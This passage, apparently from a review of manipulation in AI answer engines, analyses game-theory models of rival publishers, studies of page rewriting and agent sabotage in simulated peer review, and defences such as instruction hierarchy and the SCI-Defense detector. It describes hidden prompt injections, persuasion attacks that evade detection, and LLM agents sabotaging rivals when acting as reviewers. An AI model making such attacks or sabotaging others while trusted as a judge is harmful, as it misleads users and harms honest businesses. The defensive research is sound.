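A higher attack cost lowers the patience needed, and so does a smaller $\beta$, which makes retaliation more damaging. The success rate affects both the temptation to attack and the punishment for it. The table shows the net effect for an attack that costs 2% of the market ($c=0.02$) and a market that loses 80% of its value when both attacks work ($\beta=0.2$).

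| Success rate of attacks | One-off gain from attacking first | Loss in every later round | Patience needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.430 | 0.344 | 0.56 |
| 40% | 0.180 | 0.084 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.56 |

A partial defence against attacks does harm only if fear of retaliation was preventing them. Suppose Alder and Birch both have a patience of 0.6. When 90% of attacks succeed, neither company attacks, because retaliation would ruin the market for both. If the engine's operator cuts the success rate to 40%, the loss from retaliation shrinks by more than the gain from attacking, so both start attacking and each earns 0.416 a round instead of 0.5. The operator has to get the rate below 10% to make restraint easier than it was at 90%. Companies with a patience of 0.5 attack at both 90% and 40%, so the same cut raises their earnings from 0.156 to 0.416.

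How long the retaliation lasts also matters. Hu considers a milder strategy, tit-for-tat, in which one attack provokes one round of retaliation. The patience needed is then $1-2c/p$, which is 0.96 at a success rate of 90%, 0.90 at 40% and 0.60 at 10%. Under tit-for-tat, making attacks less reliable always helps. Hu also argues that capping the success rate can be futile, because a patient attacker would choose a weaker attack anyway to avoid destroying the market. This seems doubtful, since it assumes the victim will retaliate with an equally weak attack.

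An attack that costs 2% of the market doesn't pay even once if its success rate is below 4%. The two closed models that Khodayari and colleagues tested followed crude hidden instructions in 0.6% of attempts. At that rate, hiding an instruction pays only if it costs less than 0.3% of the market, and a line of invisible text costs well below that.

Both strategies depend on noticing attacks. Hu assumes that each provider learns after every round what the other did, and acknowledges that this is the most favourable case for restraint. Birch could find a hidden instruction in the code of Alder's page, but it can't easily trace a forum post under a false name. Nor can it infer an attack from its own visibility, because citations change so much from day to day.

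To extend the model to cover this, suppose Birch has a one-in-five chance of noticing in each round, and Alder keeps attacking until Birch does. At a success rate of 90%, the patience needed rises from 0.56 to 0.86. Birch may also retaliate by mistake. If normal fluctuations cause this in one round out of twenty, restraint lasts only about twenty rounds on average.

An established company may still be patient enough for the threat of retaliation to deter it. If it can respond every week and discounts the future by 10% a year, its patience per round is about 0.998. Two such companies could probably deter each other from attacking even if each noticed few of the other's attacks. The operator of an anonymous website that may be gone next month has little reason to care about retaliation.

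Restraint is also harder with more competitors, because each has a smaller share of the market to lose and can still win all of it. Hu concludes that a large number of attackers makes restraint easier, but the formulas for many players are inconsistent with those for two. The formulas for many players count the winner's payoff twice when only one of two attacks works. If each win is counted once and the other assumptions stay the same, four companies with a quarter of the market each need a patience of 0.81 when attacks succeed 90% of the time, and 0.92 when they succeed 40% of the time.

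In Hu's game, providers can attack only by promoting their own product. They cannot edit a rival's page or plant claims about the rival. This restriction hardly matters with two providers, because one gains whatever the other loses. With four, it excludes attacks on a single rival, which would mostly benefit the two providers not involved.

### Pages that never settle

Publishers can also change a page gradually, and they usually want it to keep its purpose. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models this as movement in a space where similar texts lie close together. Publishers try to get close to the engine's answer, which moves when they do because it is an average of the pages the engine uses, mixed with information from the language model's training. Research on competitive search, in which publishers keep editing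 their pages to climb a ranking, has usually treated the query as a fixed target instead.

The utility of publisher $i$ is

$$u_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, d(x_i, x_i^0) ,$$

where $r_i$ is its share of the attribution, $x_i$ its current page, $x_i^0$ the page it originally wrote, $d$ the squared distance between them and $\lambda_i$ how much it minds the change. The attribution shares always add up to 1, so publishers as a group can only lose by editing.

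Suppose an engine cites only the page closest to its answer. Three publishers have pages at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on a line from 0 to 1, and the answer is their average, 0.6, so the second publisher gets the citation. The first then moves its page to 0.65, halfway between the other two. This also moves the average to 0.65, so the first publisher takes the citation. The second takes it back by moving to 0.675, halfway between its rivals. The third can do the same, and the process never ends. All three would prefer to be at 0.5, but if $\lambda_i$ is 1, being elsewhere lowers a publisher's payoff by at most 0.04, while the citation adds 1.

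Dekel and colleagues prove that under this winner-takes-all rule, some contests have no stable outcome. In those contests, whatever the pages look like, at least one publisher can gain by changing its page.

A gentler, linear rule gives every publisher an equal share, then raises or lowers it in proportion to how much closer its page is to the answer than its rivals' pages are on average. Under this rule, publishers always settle if the engine uses every page and they ignore tiny gains. The proof constructs a quantity that rises with each profitable edit by exactly the amount the publisher gains. Because this quantity has a maximum and publishers ignore tiny gains, the edits eventually stop. The proof fails if the engine uses only some of the pages, as web search does, and in one example publishers then repeat the same cycle of edits without settling.

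The third rule is the share formula from earlier, with closeness to the answer as the score. It can also produce endless cycles if it rewards small differences strongly enough. In simulations with five publishers, when the engine used all five pages, a mild version always settled, and it settled faster than the linear rule.

A stable outcome isn't necessarily better for anyone. In the simulations, competition almost never settled under winner-takes-all, and publishers made large edits. But users mostly got answers closer to their question and citations closer to the answer, because publishers kept competing for the best position. The exception was when the model built its answer from all the publishers' pages without using its own knowledge. Those answers were less relevant under winner-takes-all than under the other two rules.

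Relevance here means only that two points are close together. A page that repeats the answer counts as more relevant, even if the reader learns nothing from it. The simulations contained no text, so they can't show whether the competition makes pages more accurate.

As in Hu's game, publishers can change only their own pages. But each page helps determine the answer, so an unchanged page can also lose score when a rival's edit moves the answer away from it. In the example, the first publisher's edit did this to the second publisher's page.

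### Twenty rounds of copying the winners

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) ran a repeated contest with real text. The documents came from the six domains of *C-SEO Bench*, with 20 queries per domain and five to ten documents per query. Each of the 20 rounds followed the same four steps.

1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents for each query five times, in a different order each time, and software averages the ranks.
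2. Software measures 25 features of each document, such as its length, its headings, its statistics and its similarity to the query. A statistical model picks the five features that best distinguish the top 10% of documents from the rest. The winners' average values for these features become the target.
3. GPT-5.4 mini rewrites some of the other documents, about 29% per round, to bring them closer to the target. Its instructions are to preserve the facts and invent nothing.
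4. Claude Haiku 4.5 grades the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness at the start and after every five rounds.

Ranking is a reasonable stand-in for citation here. When the ranking model also wrote answers from the documents, a document it cited outranked one it didn't cite about 85% of the time.

The rewrites deliberately made documents more like the winners, so the researchers used a rank correlation to test whether documents closer to the winners were also better. The correlation is 1 if ordering the documents by resemblance and by quality gives the same result, and 0 if the two orderings are unrelated. Between the first and last rounds it fell in all six domains, by an average of 0.068, ranging from 0.018 for books to 0.107 for web questions.

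The correlation between a document's resemblance to the winners and its quality was weak from the start, and it fell from 0.164 to 0.060 for news and from 0.110 to 0.063 for retail products.

To check whether rewriting alone caused the decline, Gao and colleagues repeated the process in three domains with randomly chosen target features. The correlation changed by +0.001 in retail (compared with −0.047 in the main experiment), +0.014 in debates (−0.065) and −0.036 in news (−0.104). Copying the winners seems to contribute to the decline, though about a third of the decline in news also occurred with random targets. The comparison for debates is weak because the correlation with random targets started at 0.009 and had little room to fall.

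Average document quality did not steadily decline; it hardly changed in several domains and rose in retail. The documents also didn't become much more alike, although the framework's full name includes "homogenization". The winning documents became a less reliable guide to quality for companies that copied them, but the experiment doesn't show that readers ended up with worse pages.

The instruction to preserve facts may have helped. A separate model checked 3,472 of the rewrites and found invented material in 3.4% of them. Real competitors can leave that instruction out. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) simulated "citation wars" in which rewriting did lower quality and add unsupported claims. The creators in *CHASE* were also unusually simple competitors. Each rewrote only its own document, copied whatever had just won and did not anticipate its rivals'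 next moves.

### Rewriting with the rivals' pages in view

A competitor can also read its rivals' pages before it edits its own. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, trained a small model to do this. The model reads a query and five competing pages, then chooses which of 15 rewriting methods to combine for one of those pages. For example, it might avoid adding statistics if the other pages already have many.

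When rival pages stayed the same, the chosen page's position-weighted share of the answer rose from 20.0% to 32.6%, which in the share model means its weight nearly doubled. The best earlier automated method reached 28.0%.

The researchers then rewrote between one and four of the rival pages, using a mixture of older methods. Every approach did worse as more rivals changed. Between no rewritten rivals and four, the trained model's result fell by 11.4%, less than any other method's. Against four rewritten rivals, pages rewritten with a single method fell below the 20% a page gets when nobody rewrites anything. Leaving the page alone would have been no safer, as unedited pages averaged 18.0% across all levels of adoption. Sourirajan and colleagues describe this as a penalty for unoptimised content, but it is probably just displacement, because the share formula produces the same loss whenever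 rivals' weights rise.

The trained model's gains came with a loss of faithfulness to the original page. A language model graded faithfulness, and the score fell from 8.29 without rewriting to 4.90. The grade measures any departure from the original, so correct additions can lower it as well as false ones. The researchers treat the drop as a limitation and want future methods to require faithfulness.

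The model looks for weaknesses in rival pages but can edit only its own, and the rival pages don't change while it works. If all five publishers used the same tool, each would choose its methods based on pages that were about to change.

### If everyone could also demote

None of these five studies lets a competitor act on a rival's text, reputation or availability, so they don't show what happens when all competitors demote each other. The share model does predict an outcome, for example when the four camera makers have a 20% share each and "no recommendation" has the other 20%.

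| What all four makers do | Each maker's share | No recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| Double their own weight | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Halve one rival's weight, each choosing a different rival | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Halve every rival's weight | 8.3% | 66.7% |

If all four makers attack all their rivals, each loses more than half its share. But a maker that stopped while the others continued would fall further, to 6.7%. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, unlike the one in the skincare test. If the answer always had to recommend a camera, every row would leave the makers with 25% each, and they would lose only the money they spent. The harm from universal demotion therefore depends on whether the engine or the user can choose none of the cameras.

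The closest thing to a test is *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), which simulates scientific publishing. Fifty agents run by a language model go through ten rounds of submission and peer review. They choose which ideas to submit and how, and can sabotage rivals' papers when they review them. Ten of the agents are split into two rings of five, whose members can favour one another's papers.

In two versions of the game, ring members used 75% and 80% of their chances to sabotage outsiders, while agents outside the rings used 12% and 20% of their chances to sabotage. This partly makes sense, because a ring that counts its members' successes together keeps more of the benefit of an attack, as four companies sharing a marketing agency might. But ring members still sabotaged in 39% of cases when the researchers told them to count only their own papers, so membership itself seems to have made the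 agents more hostile.

These results come from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and other models may behave differently. The agents made their author and reviewer decisions separately, so the simulation doesn't show how they would split a limited budget between improving their own work and harming someone else's.

*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) had language models compete in debates, and in one version the agents judged one another. The researchers found signs of strategic voting, including agents deliberately rating opponents negatively to protect themselves. A fair judge reduced excessive competition, while a biased one did not. Increasing the group from four agents to ten did not significantly change how competitively they behaved. This doesn't support the prediction that larger groups sabotage less, but sabotage was only one part of the competitive behaviour measured.

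Researchers could test demotion in an answer engine by giving several companies a fixed budget to spend on their own pages or on posts about a rival, then varying the number of companies. Martinez recommends testing GEO methods with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of documents treated, and also measuring what happens to the untreated ones. An experiment on attacks could use the same levels. If every company were attacked, the engine might recommend nothing, as the share model predicts. It might instead discount accusations that everyone makes, as the models in the skincare test discounted a clinical trial that all nine brands claimed to have passed.

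## How platforms detect manipulation and change what ranking rewards

The company that runs an answer engine can act against manipulation by changing which pages reach the model, how the model reads them and what makes a page rank well. Most defences target self-promotion, and they vary in how well they protect a business from attacks by its rivals.

| Defence | Self-promotion | Demotion | What gets through |
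|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering spam before retrieval | Blocks hidden text, bought links and mass-produced pages | Blocks attacks only if they look like spam | A believable false post on a good forum |
| Ranking trusted instructions above web text | Blocks "recommend only us" | Blocks "ignore the others" | False claims that contain no order |
| Judging each source separately | Little effect | Stops one page from lowering the score of another | Attacks that the engine counts as evidence about the rival |
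| Requiring corroboration | Blocks praise from a single source | Blocks accusations from a single source | Claims planted on many websites |
| Detecting persuasive structure | Blocks pages that argue hard for themselves | Blocks pages that run down named rivals | Invented statistics, exaggerated relevance |
| Showing why a source was chosen | Exposes it but doesn't block it | Exposes it but doesn't block it | Anything the user doesn't check |

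### Spam filters and the rules behind them

Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its spam policies cover AI Overviews and AI Mode. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that this applied existing rules and added no new ones. Google's definition of spam previously covered attempts to deceive users or to get content ranked highly. It now also names attempts to manipulate AI responses, according to Search Engine Land.

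Google's current policy forbids hidden text, bought links and "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages, with or without AI, mainly to manipulate rankings. Automated systems look for violations, and human reviewers can impose a penalty called a manual action. Either can demote a website or remove it from the results.

Most of the listed practices are forms of self-promotion. A false post about Birch's shutters might break the rule against scams, which mentions displaying false information about a business, or the rule against spam in forums. But a filter would have to detect that the post is false, and removing all of Reddit over one bad comment would make little sense. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, reports on a Cornell Tech paper that shows why the policy is difficult to enforce at the source.

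Google has been enforcing its spam rules more often. It released four spam updates between March and September 2026, compared with one in all of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Prediction*. The article, by a consultant who works with penalised websites, also reports that lists in which a company ranks itself first seem to have lost some of their effect in AI Overviews. Search Engine Roundtable's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* says Google may also be issuing more manual actions. These are outsiders' observations, and they don't show how much manipulation of AI answers Google has stopped.

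Microsoft introduced a rule for language models earlier, in 2024, when it told website owners not to put prompt injections on their pages or they could be demoted or delisted, according to Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*. It rewrote the guidelines in February 2026. Search Engine Journal reports that they now have a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation, and that the rule against keyword stuffing also covers language engineered to trigger citations. In the same guidelines, Microsoft accepts GEO as a normal activity and advises owners to state facts directly and put essential information near the top. The line between following this advice and engineering language to trigger citations isn't obvious.

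OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable rule for website owners, but it may be filtering sources by limiting which websites ChatGPT searches. *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries*, a practitioner's article in Search Engine Journal, infers that ChatGPT increasingly restricts its searches to particular websites, partly to avoid spam. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 3.83% in late July and early August 2026 to 0.52% in mid-August, according to Search Engine Journal's *Spam Update, Generative UI In AIOs, Reddit Drop* (2026). The first drop coincided with more of these restricted searches, but nobody has explained the second. If OpenAI did reduce its use of Reddit to avoid planted posts, it also excluded some honest complaints from customers.

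*Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* (Southern, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic's updated usage policy targets the seeding of search results and AI answers with misleading content. This could cover false accusations as well as false praise. But the policy applies only to people using Claude, and an agency can switch to another model.

### Separating web text from instructions

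Developers can train a model to give trusted instructions priority over retrieved text, a method called the instruction hierarchy. Xu and colleagues list it among the existing defences. Where it works, it blocks promotion and demotion equally, because an instruction's priority depends on its source, not its content.

The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft (2026) reported get around this because they submit a company's text as if the user had typed it. An assistant that treats user input as trusted will treat that text the same way, so it needs a further safeguard, such as asking the user before it saves a company as a trusted source. Microsoft has added protections to Copilot and is adding more, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026).

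### Judging sources separately and requiring corroboration

A page can also influence a model through ordinary claims. An engine could limit this influence by having the model score each page without access to the others. The claim in Alder's table that the Birch overheats would then have no effect on the score of Birch's page, although Alder could still inflate its own page's score.

In Chu and Hou's skincare test, models gave less weight to a clinical-trial claim once many brands made it. A model that scores each page separately can't detect this repetition, and might give full weight to the same false claim nine times.

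As a compromise, an engine can draft an answer from each page separately and keep only the statements that several drafts share. If it reads five pages and requires three to agree, one dishonest page can't add praise or an accusation. But the rule works only if the sources are independent. Liu and colleagues posted about their made-up concept on several websites, and an engine that counted websites would have treated those articles as agreement.

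Xu and colleagues simulated an attacker who published a second page to support the invented claims on the first. When the platform checked the claims against the second page, it failed to detect that a substantial share of them were invented.

Requiring corroboration also delays new information that is true. The first reviewer to find that a camera overheats has nobody to confirm it, and neither does Alder when it first publishes its cold-weather battery test. A strict requirement would hold back some honest criticism and some news of real improvements.

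### Detecting a page that argues too hard

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for texts like CORE's, which read naturally and contain no instructions. In its example, text added to a listing for a car hose describes a buyer's needs, names rival hoses that supposedly failed and concludes that this one is best. The added text moved the hose from tenth place to first.

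In the threat model, the attacker controls one listing and can rewrite or extend it. The attacker can test versions on a ranking model, but cannot edit other listings and doesn't know about the defence. The platform sees all the listings, usually ten, before it ranks them.

A language model gives each listing a score from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, signs of popularity, urgency, comparisons that disparage competitors, and a story that leads to a verdict. If $s_j$ is the score for device $j$, $w_j$ its weight and $m$ the highest of the five scores, the total is

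$$S = \max\Big(\sum_j w_j s_j,\; b(m)\Big), \qquad b(m) = 0.5 + 0.6\,(m - 0.65) ,$$

where $b(m)$ counts only if $m$ is at least 0.65. The system flags a listing when $S$ reaches 0.55. A highest score of 0.7 gives 0.53 and one of 0.8 gives 0.59, so a single device used forcefully is enough. The hose scored 0.9 for its story, which makes its total 0.65. Two simpler filters look for unnatural strings and for text stuffed with search terms. Flagged listings go to the bottom of the ranking, and the platform records the reason.

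Yu and colleagues tested the system on 1,152 CORE attacks on product listings and web pages. It detected 89.6% of the attacks written as reasoning and 96.2% of those written as customer reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It stopped 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed a page into the top three. It was weaker on web pages, where it detected 50% of the reasoning attacks and 77% of the review attacks, probably because an argument for an informational page sounds less like a sales pitch than an argument for a product does.

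Simpler defences worked about as well against the attacks but did more harm to honest sellers. In a smaller test, paraphrasing every listing pushed 4.0% of honest listings out of the top three, and cutting every description to 500 characters pushed out 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

The researchers then tried other kinds of manipulation without changing the thresholds.

| Change to the listing | Share flagged |
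|---|---|
| Appeals to authority | 100% |
| Fake signs of popularity | 100% |
| Invented quotations | 69.8% |
| Amplified specifications | 30.8% |
| A gentle mix of methods | 25.8% |
| SEO stuffing | 25.0% |
| StealthRank's optimised passages | 22% |
| Added citations | 12.7% |
| Added statistics | 2.7% |
| Authoritative tone | 2.1% |
| A list of every possible use | 0.8% |
| Harmless changes of style | 1.7% |

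SCI-Defense detects arguments rather than false claims, so it misses most invented statistics. Many of the manipulations it missed had little effect. The older GEO rewrites, for example, got a product into the top three for 7% to 9% of queries, compared with 7.1% without a rewrite. But a long list of uses improved a product's rank in 17.5% of queries and almost always escaped detection. SCI-Defense also missed most shortened CORE attacks. These reached the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, compared with 51% at full length, and SCI-Defense lowered the shortened attacks' success rate only to between 15% and 19%.

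The score for disparaging comparisons gives rivals some protection. Without it, detection of reasoning attacks fell from 89.6% to 76.9%. But the judge doesn't check whether a claim is true, so it could flag a forceful but accurate warning about a competitor. The ranking model also reads a flagged page before the platform moves it to the bottom, so an accusation could still push the accused product below other honest listings. Removing flagged pages before ranking, which the researchers mention as an alternative, would prevent this. Neither version deals with false posts on other websites.

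GPT-4o mini wrote the attacks, ranked the listings and judged them, so it may have recognised its own style easily. The larger GPT-4o made the same decision as the judge in 98.9% of cases, but it is from the same model family. The paper lists TopCited.ai, a company that already uses SCI-Defense, among its authors' affiliations.

### Showing why a source was chosen

If a platform records why it demoted a listing, it can tell the seller, who can then appeal. Users of an answer engine usually see only the pages it cites. When Nestaas and colleagues hid an instruction in a page to silence other publishers, Bing mostly left that page out of its citations. A list of every page the model had read would have given users and the silenced publishers a way to find it.

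Google lets users choose preferred sources, which can carry a badge in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Users had selected more than 600,000 sources by August 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. The badge shows users that they chose the website, but doesn't show why the model relied on it for a particular claim.

### Why penalties wear out

A seller who loses rank to a filter can rewrite the page and try again. In August 2026, Xu and colleagues simulated this as a repeated contest with five documents per question. The seller uses AutoGEO, an automated rewriter, to make a page more likely to be cited. The platform compares the page before and after the rewrite, infers which patterns the rewriter uses, moves suspicious pages later in the model's context and warns the model about them. The seller then sees the defence and rewrites the page again.

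Over five rounds of shopping questions, the warning soon lost most of its effect. The quality of the pages and the usefulness of the answers both fell below their levels without any rewriting. By the fifth round, a page comparing the video games ARK and Roblox included the phrase "over 100 unique dinosaurs" and contained four to six claims that the original did not support.

The researchers explain this with a version of the share formula that separates a page's quality from its manipulation. Page $i$ has the score

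$$v_i = \beta q_i - \alpha m_i + b_i ,$$

and the formula turns these scores into each page's chance of being cited.

Here $q_i$ is how useful the content is, $m_i$ how strongly it shows signs of manipulation, $\beta$ the weight the engine gives to quality, $\alpha$ the strength of the platform's penalty, and $b_i$ random noise.

The trouble is that good pages also show these signs. A careful camera comparison has clear headings, figures and an answer near the top, which is what a rewriter adds to a poor one. Penalising those features therefore hides good pages too. For small penalties, the platform's best choice is

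$$\alpha^* = \max\left(0,\; \frac{B - \mu\beta\rho\,\sigma_q\sigma_m}{Q+\gamma}\right) .$$

$B$ measures how much visibility a small penalty takes from manipulated pages, and $\mu$ measures how much the platform wants to avoid suppressing good pages. $\rho$ is the correlation between quality and manipulation, and $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_m$ measure how much each varies between pages. $Q+\gamma$ reflects how quickly a stronger penalty stops being worthwhile.

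Suppose $B$ is 0.3, $\mu\beta\sigma_q\sigma_m$ is 0.5 and $Q+\gamma$ is 1. If quality and manipulation are uncorrelated, the best penalty is 0.3. It falls to 0.15 at a correlation of 0.3 and to zero at 0.6. Above that, the platform does best by not penalizing manipulation. A penalty also gives the seller no reason to add anything useful, so disguising the manipulation may be the cheapest response.

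### Crediting facts that the platform can check

Xu and colleagues propose adding a reward, in a system called VCR. A language model compares the old and new versions of a page and counts the facts that the old version supports and the new one makes easier to find. If there are $n_i$ of them, the page earns a credit of

$$r_i = \lambda \min(c_{\max},\; c_n n_i) ,$$

where $c_n$ is the credit per fact, $c_{\max}$ a cap and $\lambda$ the strength of the reward. The platform subtracts this from the page's suspicion score, which is the degree to which the page matches known manipulation patterns, $M_i$, multiplied by the size of the recent edit, $\Delta_i$:

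$$s_i = M_i \Delta_i - r_i .$$

Pages with lower scores come earlier in the model's context. The platform removes none of them.

In the paper's example, a seller rewrites a page about earbuds. The new version highlights the eight-hour battery life, the sweat resistance and the weight of each earbud. The old page supports all three claims, so $n_i$ is 3. The new version also calls the earbuds "expert-recommended" and "industry-leading". The old page supports neither phrase, so they get no credit and add to the suspicion.

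With made-up values, suppose the page matches the suspicious patterns at 0.8, the edit has a size of 0.5, and each highlighted fact earns a credit of 0.1, up to a total of 0.4. Multiplying the match by the edit size gives a suspicion of 0.4, and subtracting 0.3 for three facts leaves a score of 0.1. If deleting the two phrases halves the match, the score falls to −0.1 and the page moves forward. Highlighting ten facts would earn only the capped 0.4.

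Each defence's score is the percentage of a rewritten page's visibility that the defence takes away plus the percentage change in the page's visibility from before any rewriting. On shopping questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the engine, removing suspicious pages took away 50.2% but left creators 50.8% below their original visibility, scoring −0.6. The warning scored 0.7. VCR took away 14.4% and left creators 2.2% above their original visibility, scoring 16.6. Across three sets of questions and three engines, VCR beat the best alternative by an average of 12.1 points, ranging from 2.2 to 24.1.

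The 12.1 points are hard to interpret. If $g_0$ is a page's original visibility, $g_a$ its visibility after rewriting with no defence and $g_d$ its visibility with the defence, the total works out as

$$\text{Net} = \frac{g_d}{g_0}\left(1 - \frac{g_0}{g_a}\right) .$$

A defence can therefore score well only if the rewriting would have raised the page's visibility without the defence. In the shopping test, the published figures imply that, on an engine with no defence, rewrites made under VCR would have raised visibility by 19% and those made under the warning by less than 1%. VCR may lead sellers to write better pages, which engines then prefer, but visibility would also rise if the rewrites were just more effective self-promotion.

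Direct measures of quality suggest a modest benefit. A language model scored the rewritten pages 0.760 on average under VCR and 0.724 under the warning, and the answers 0.520 and 0.506, respectively. The ARK and Roblox page had one unsupported claim under VCR after five rounds. The reward and the penalty were both necessary. Sellers collected credits while continuing to manipulate if there was no penalty, and the total stayed near zero without the reward. VCR still did better than the warning when the seller knew its rules.

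VCR needs a copy of each page from before the edit. A search engine that regularly stores pages may have one, but an engine that fetches pages only when a user asks a question may not. Xu and colleagues cite older research in which about 40% of pages changed within a week and about 8% were new. They argue that a new page can't earn credit but can still be penalized. Yet their algorithm sets the edit size, and therefore the suspicion score, to zero when no edit has been recorded. A GEO agency that publishes 13 new posts would face only the general warning to the model, whether the posts praise its client or attack a competitor.

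VCR also treats the old page as the standard of truth, so a false claim earns credit if it was already there. It rewards better presentation of existing facts but not other improvements. If Alder adds the results of its freezer test, they earn no credit because the old page didn't contain them, and they may even look suspicious. A page that was clear from the start earns no credit either, while a seller could bury facts in one version to be rewarded for highlighting them in the next.

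### Giving writers a reason to make good pages

Even without manipulation, a search engine has to give people a reason to write. Wu and colleagues modelled this for AI Overviews. In their model, a page with appeal $x_i$ at position $j$ gets $x_i p_j$ clicks, and each increase in appeal costs its creator more than the last, for instance with a total cost of $\gamma x_i^2$.

The estimates of $p_j$ come from 50 people who each completed 24 search tasks. Without an overview, the chance that someone looked at the first result was 99%. It fell to 76% with an overview that cited nothing, and to 48% with one that cited four other pages. Across all positions, people looked at an average of 4.66 pages without an overview, 3.10 with one without citations and 3.82 with one that had them. Everyone saw the three designs in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results.

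A simplified calculation shows the effect on effort. If a creator's place is fixed and $\gamma$ is 1, the best level of appeal is half of $p_j$. For the top page, that is 0.50 without an overview and 0.24 when the overview cites only other pages. If the overview always cites the top page, in one of its four places chosen at random, the page's total exposure is 0.89 and its best level of appeal is 0.45.

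In the full model, creators also compete for rank. An overview could raise the search engine's profit at first, because users liked the quick answer. But once creators adjusted, profit was below its original level in every setting tested, because poorer pages also made the overviews worse. Wu and colleagues recommend that the search engine cite pages so that all but the last-ranked gain the same amount of expected attention. They also recommend paying creators according to how appealing their pages are, at the same rate for all but the last-ranked. If experts and non-experts compete, the experts may get a higher rate. With both remedies, profit rose in every setting and in most settings exceeded its level without overviews.

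They advise search engines to use strong incentives for topics that are expensive to write about, such as specialised or academic ones, if each user brings in enough revenue. If revenue per user is too low, engines should be cautious about showing overviews for those topics. For topics that are cheap to write about, such as entertainment, payments help little, and improving the overview and its citations helps more.

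The payments also favour improvement over demotion. With a payment rate of $c$, a creator earns $x_i(p_j + c)$ before costs. The payment increases the gain from making a page more appealing. It doesn't change the gain from moving up one place by pushing a rival down, unless the move lifts the creator out of last place. But the model assumes that only costly effort can make a page more appealing. An engine that measured appeal by clicks would also pay for misleading headlines.

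### Honest pages that get penalised

Even if a filter has a low error rate, many of the pages it penalises can be honest when attacks are rare. Suppose a shop has 10,000 listings and 100 of them contain CORE attacks. At its measured rates, SCI-Defense would catch about 93 attacks and wrongly flag about 119 honest listings, so more than half of the listings it demoted would be honest. If 1,000 listings contained attacks, about a tenth of the demoted listings would be honest.

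Fear of a wrongful penalty can also discourage publishers from improving their pages. Suppose Alder has 25% of an answer and a 1% chance that a filter will remove its page. Adding a detailed comparison would raise its share to 26% but also raise the risk to 5%, because the page would look more like a manipulated one. Alder's expected share would fall from 24.75% to 24.7%, so it would do slightly better without the comparison. An improvement that raised its share to 40% with the same risk would still be worthwhile.

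Google tells websites hit by a spam update that changes may help them recover if its automated systems learn over a period of months that the site follows the rules. This advice is of little help to an owner who broke none. Google's John Mueller confirmed in Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026) that a website's past can also hurt a new owner "for a while". The consultant writing in Search Engine Journal has seen dozens of websites lose almost as much as pure spam sites after only experimenting with "gray area" tactics.

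Website owners can contest some penalties. Google prohibits publishing other companies' content on a website mainly to exploit that website's reputation. It notifies owners affected by this rule and lets them ask for a review. In the European Economic Area, it promises a quick reply and offers mediation. Manual actions under this rule don't affect the results that users in that area see.

When Google receives many valid copyright or defamation complaints about pages on a website, it also ranks the site's other pages lower. If Google accepts false complaints as valid, a competitor can lower the ranking of pages it never complained about.

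## What the law says about misleading an answer engine and disparaging a rival

Suppose Alder publishes a page for answer engines, claiming that the Birch's battery can catch fire while charging. No Birch has ever caught fire, and Alder hasn't tested one. Some engines use the page as a source and warn buyers against the Birch. Birch can report the false claim to the platforms, but it needs a court or a regulator to make Alder withdraw the claim or pay for the harm it caused.

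The United States, the European Union and China all treat such a page differently from praise or a fair comparison.

| What Alder publishes | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The best camera for beginners" | Usually lawful, as a boast that nobody takes literally | Usually lawful, for the same reason | Unlawful in advertising, with narrow exemptions |
| A true comparison of battery life | Lawful | Lawful if the comparison is objective and buyers can check it | Lawful if accurate, but advertisements may not belittle a rival's product |
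| An invented test of its own camera | False advertising | Misleading commercial practice | False commercial publicity |
| The false fire warning | False advertising, possibly trade libel | Unlawful comparative advertising | Commercial defamation |

The law exempts boasts on the assumption that readers discount them. A model might not, since most of the models Vishwakarma and colleagues tested favoured confident wording.

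### The fire warning in the United States

The Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute, also lets businesses sue over false advertising. Section 43(a)(1)(B) applies to commercial advertising that misrepresents the qualities of the advertiser's own goods or anyone else's, so it covers both the invented test and the fire warning. Birch must show that the claim was false or misleading, that it deceived or was likely to deceive a substantial part of its audience, that it mattered to buyers, and that it harmed or was likely to harm Birch. Birch doesn't have to show that Alder meant to lie. Courts generally presume that a literally false claim deceived people. If the claim is true but misleading, Birch needs evidence of deception, such as a consumer survey.

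Trade libel, a claim under state law, is harder to prove. Birch must show that Alder knew the warning was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Alder didn't test any batteries, which helps Birch show this. But Birch usually also has to identify specific financial losses, such as an order a shop cancelled because of the warning. A general fall in sales may not be enough.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has had a rule against fake reviews since October 2024. The rule doesn't cover an ordinary product page, but it would apply if Alder wrote the warning as a review by an invented customer, with or without a language model, or paid for reviews on condition that they were negative. It also forbids a business from presenting a website it controls as an independent reviewer of products that include its own. Alder may therefore rank its camera first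 on its own website if the claims are true, but not on a website posing as an independent magazine. The penalty for a knowing violation can exceed $50,000. Birch can't sue under this rule and can only complain to the FTC.

### The fire warning in the European Union

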